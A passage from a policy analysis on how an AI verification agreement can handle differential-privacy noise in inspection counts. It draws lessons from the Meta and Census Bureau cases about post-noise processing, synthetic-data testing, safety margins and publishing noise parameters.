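In the Meta and census cases, much of the bias came from calculations done after the noise was added. An AI agreement should therefore require the facility to release the noised count unchanged, even if it is negative, and require the verifier to use that count in its tests and averages.

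The parties should also test the complete calculation on synthetic records for which they know the correct answers. The tests must have counts of similar size to the real inspections and a similar number of cases near the threshold. Guidehouse's estimate of the noise effect moved from −21.3 to +0.6 points as the synthetic data changed, so one test at the start of a long agreement would not be enough.

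A wide margin makes a verdict much easier to defend. In October 2024, Meta would have met its targets comfortably even without any of the synthetic noise effect. A requirement that districts have exactly equal populations leaves no such margin. Checking an AI developer close to its compute cap would likewise take a more precise figure than checking one that uses half its allowance, but the verifier can't know in advance which kind it is inspecting.

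Everyone who has to judge the result needs the noise settings. The Census Bureau published its ε, and Evans and King's corrections depend on knowing the noise variance. Guidehouse's 2024 report refers readers to the January 2023 agreement for the settings in the Meta case. For an inspection, it would be better to print the noise distribution, its scale and any later processing beside every figure. This wouldn't reveal a developer's secrets as long as the scale didn't depend on confidential records.
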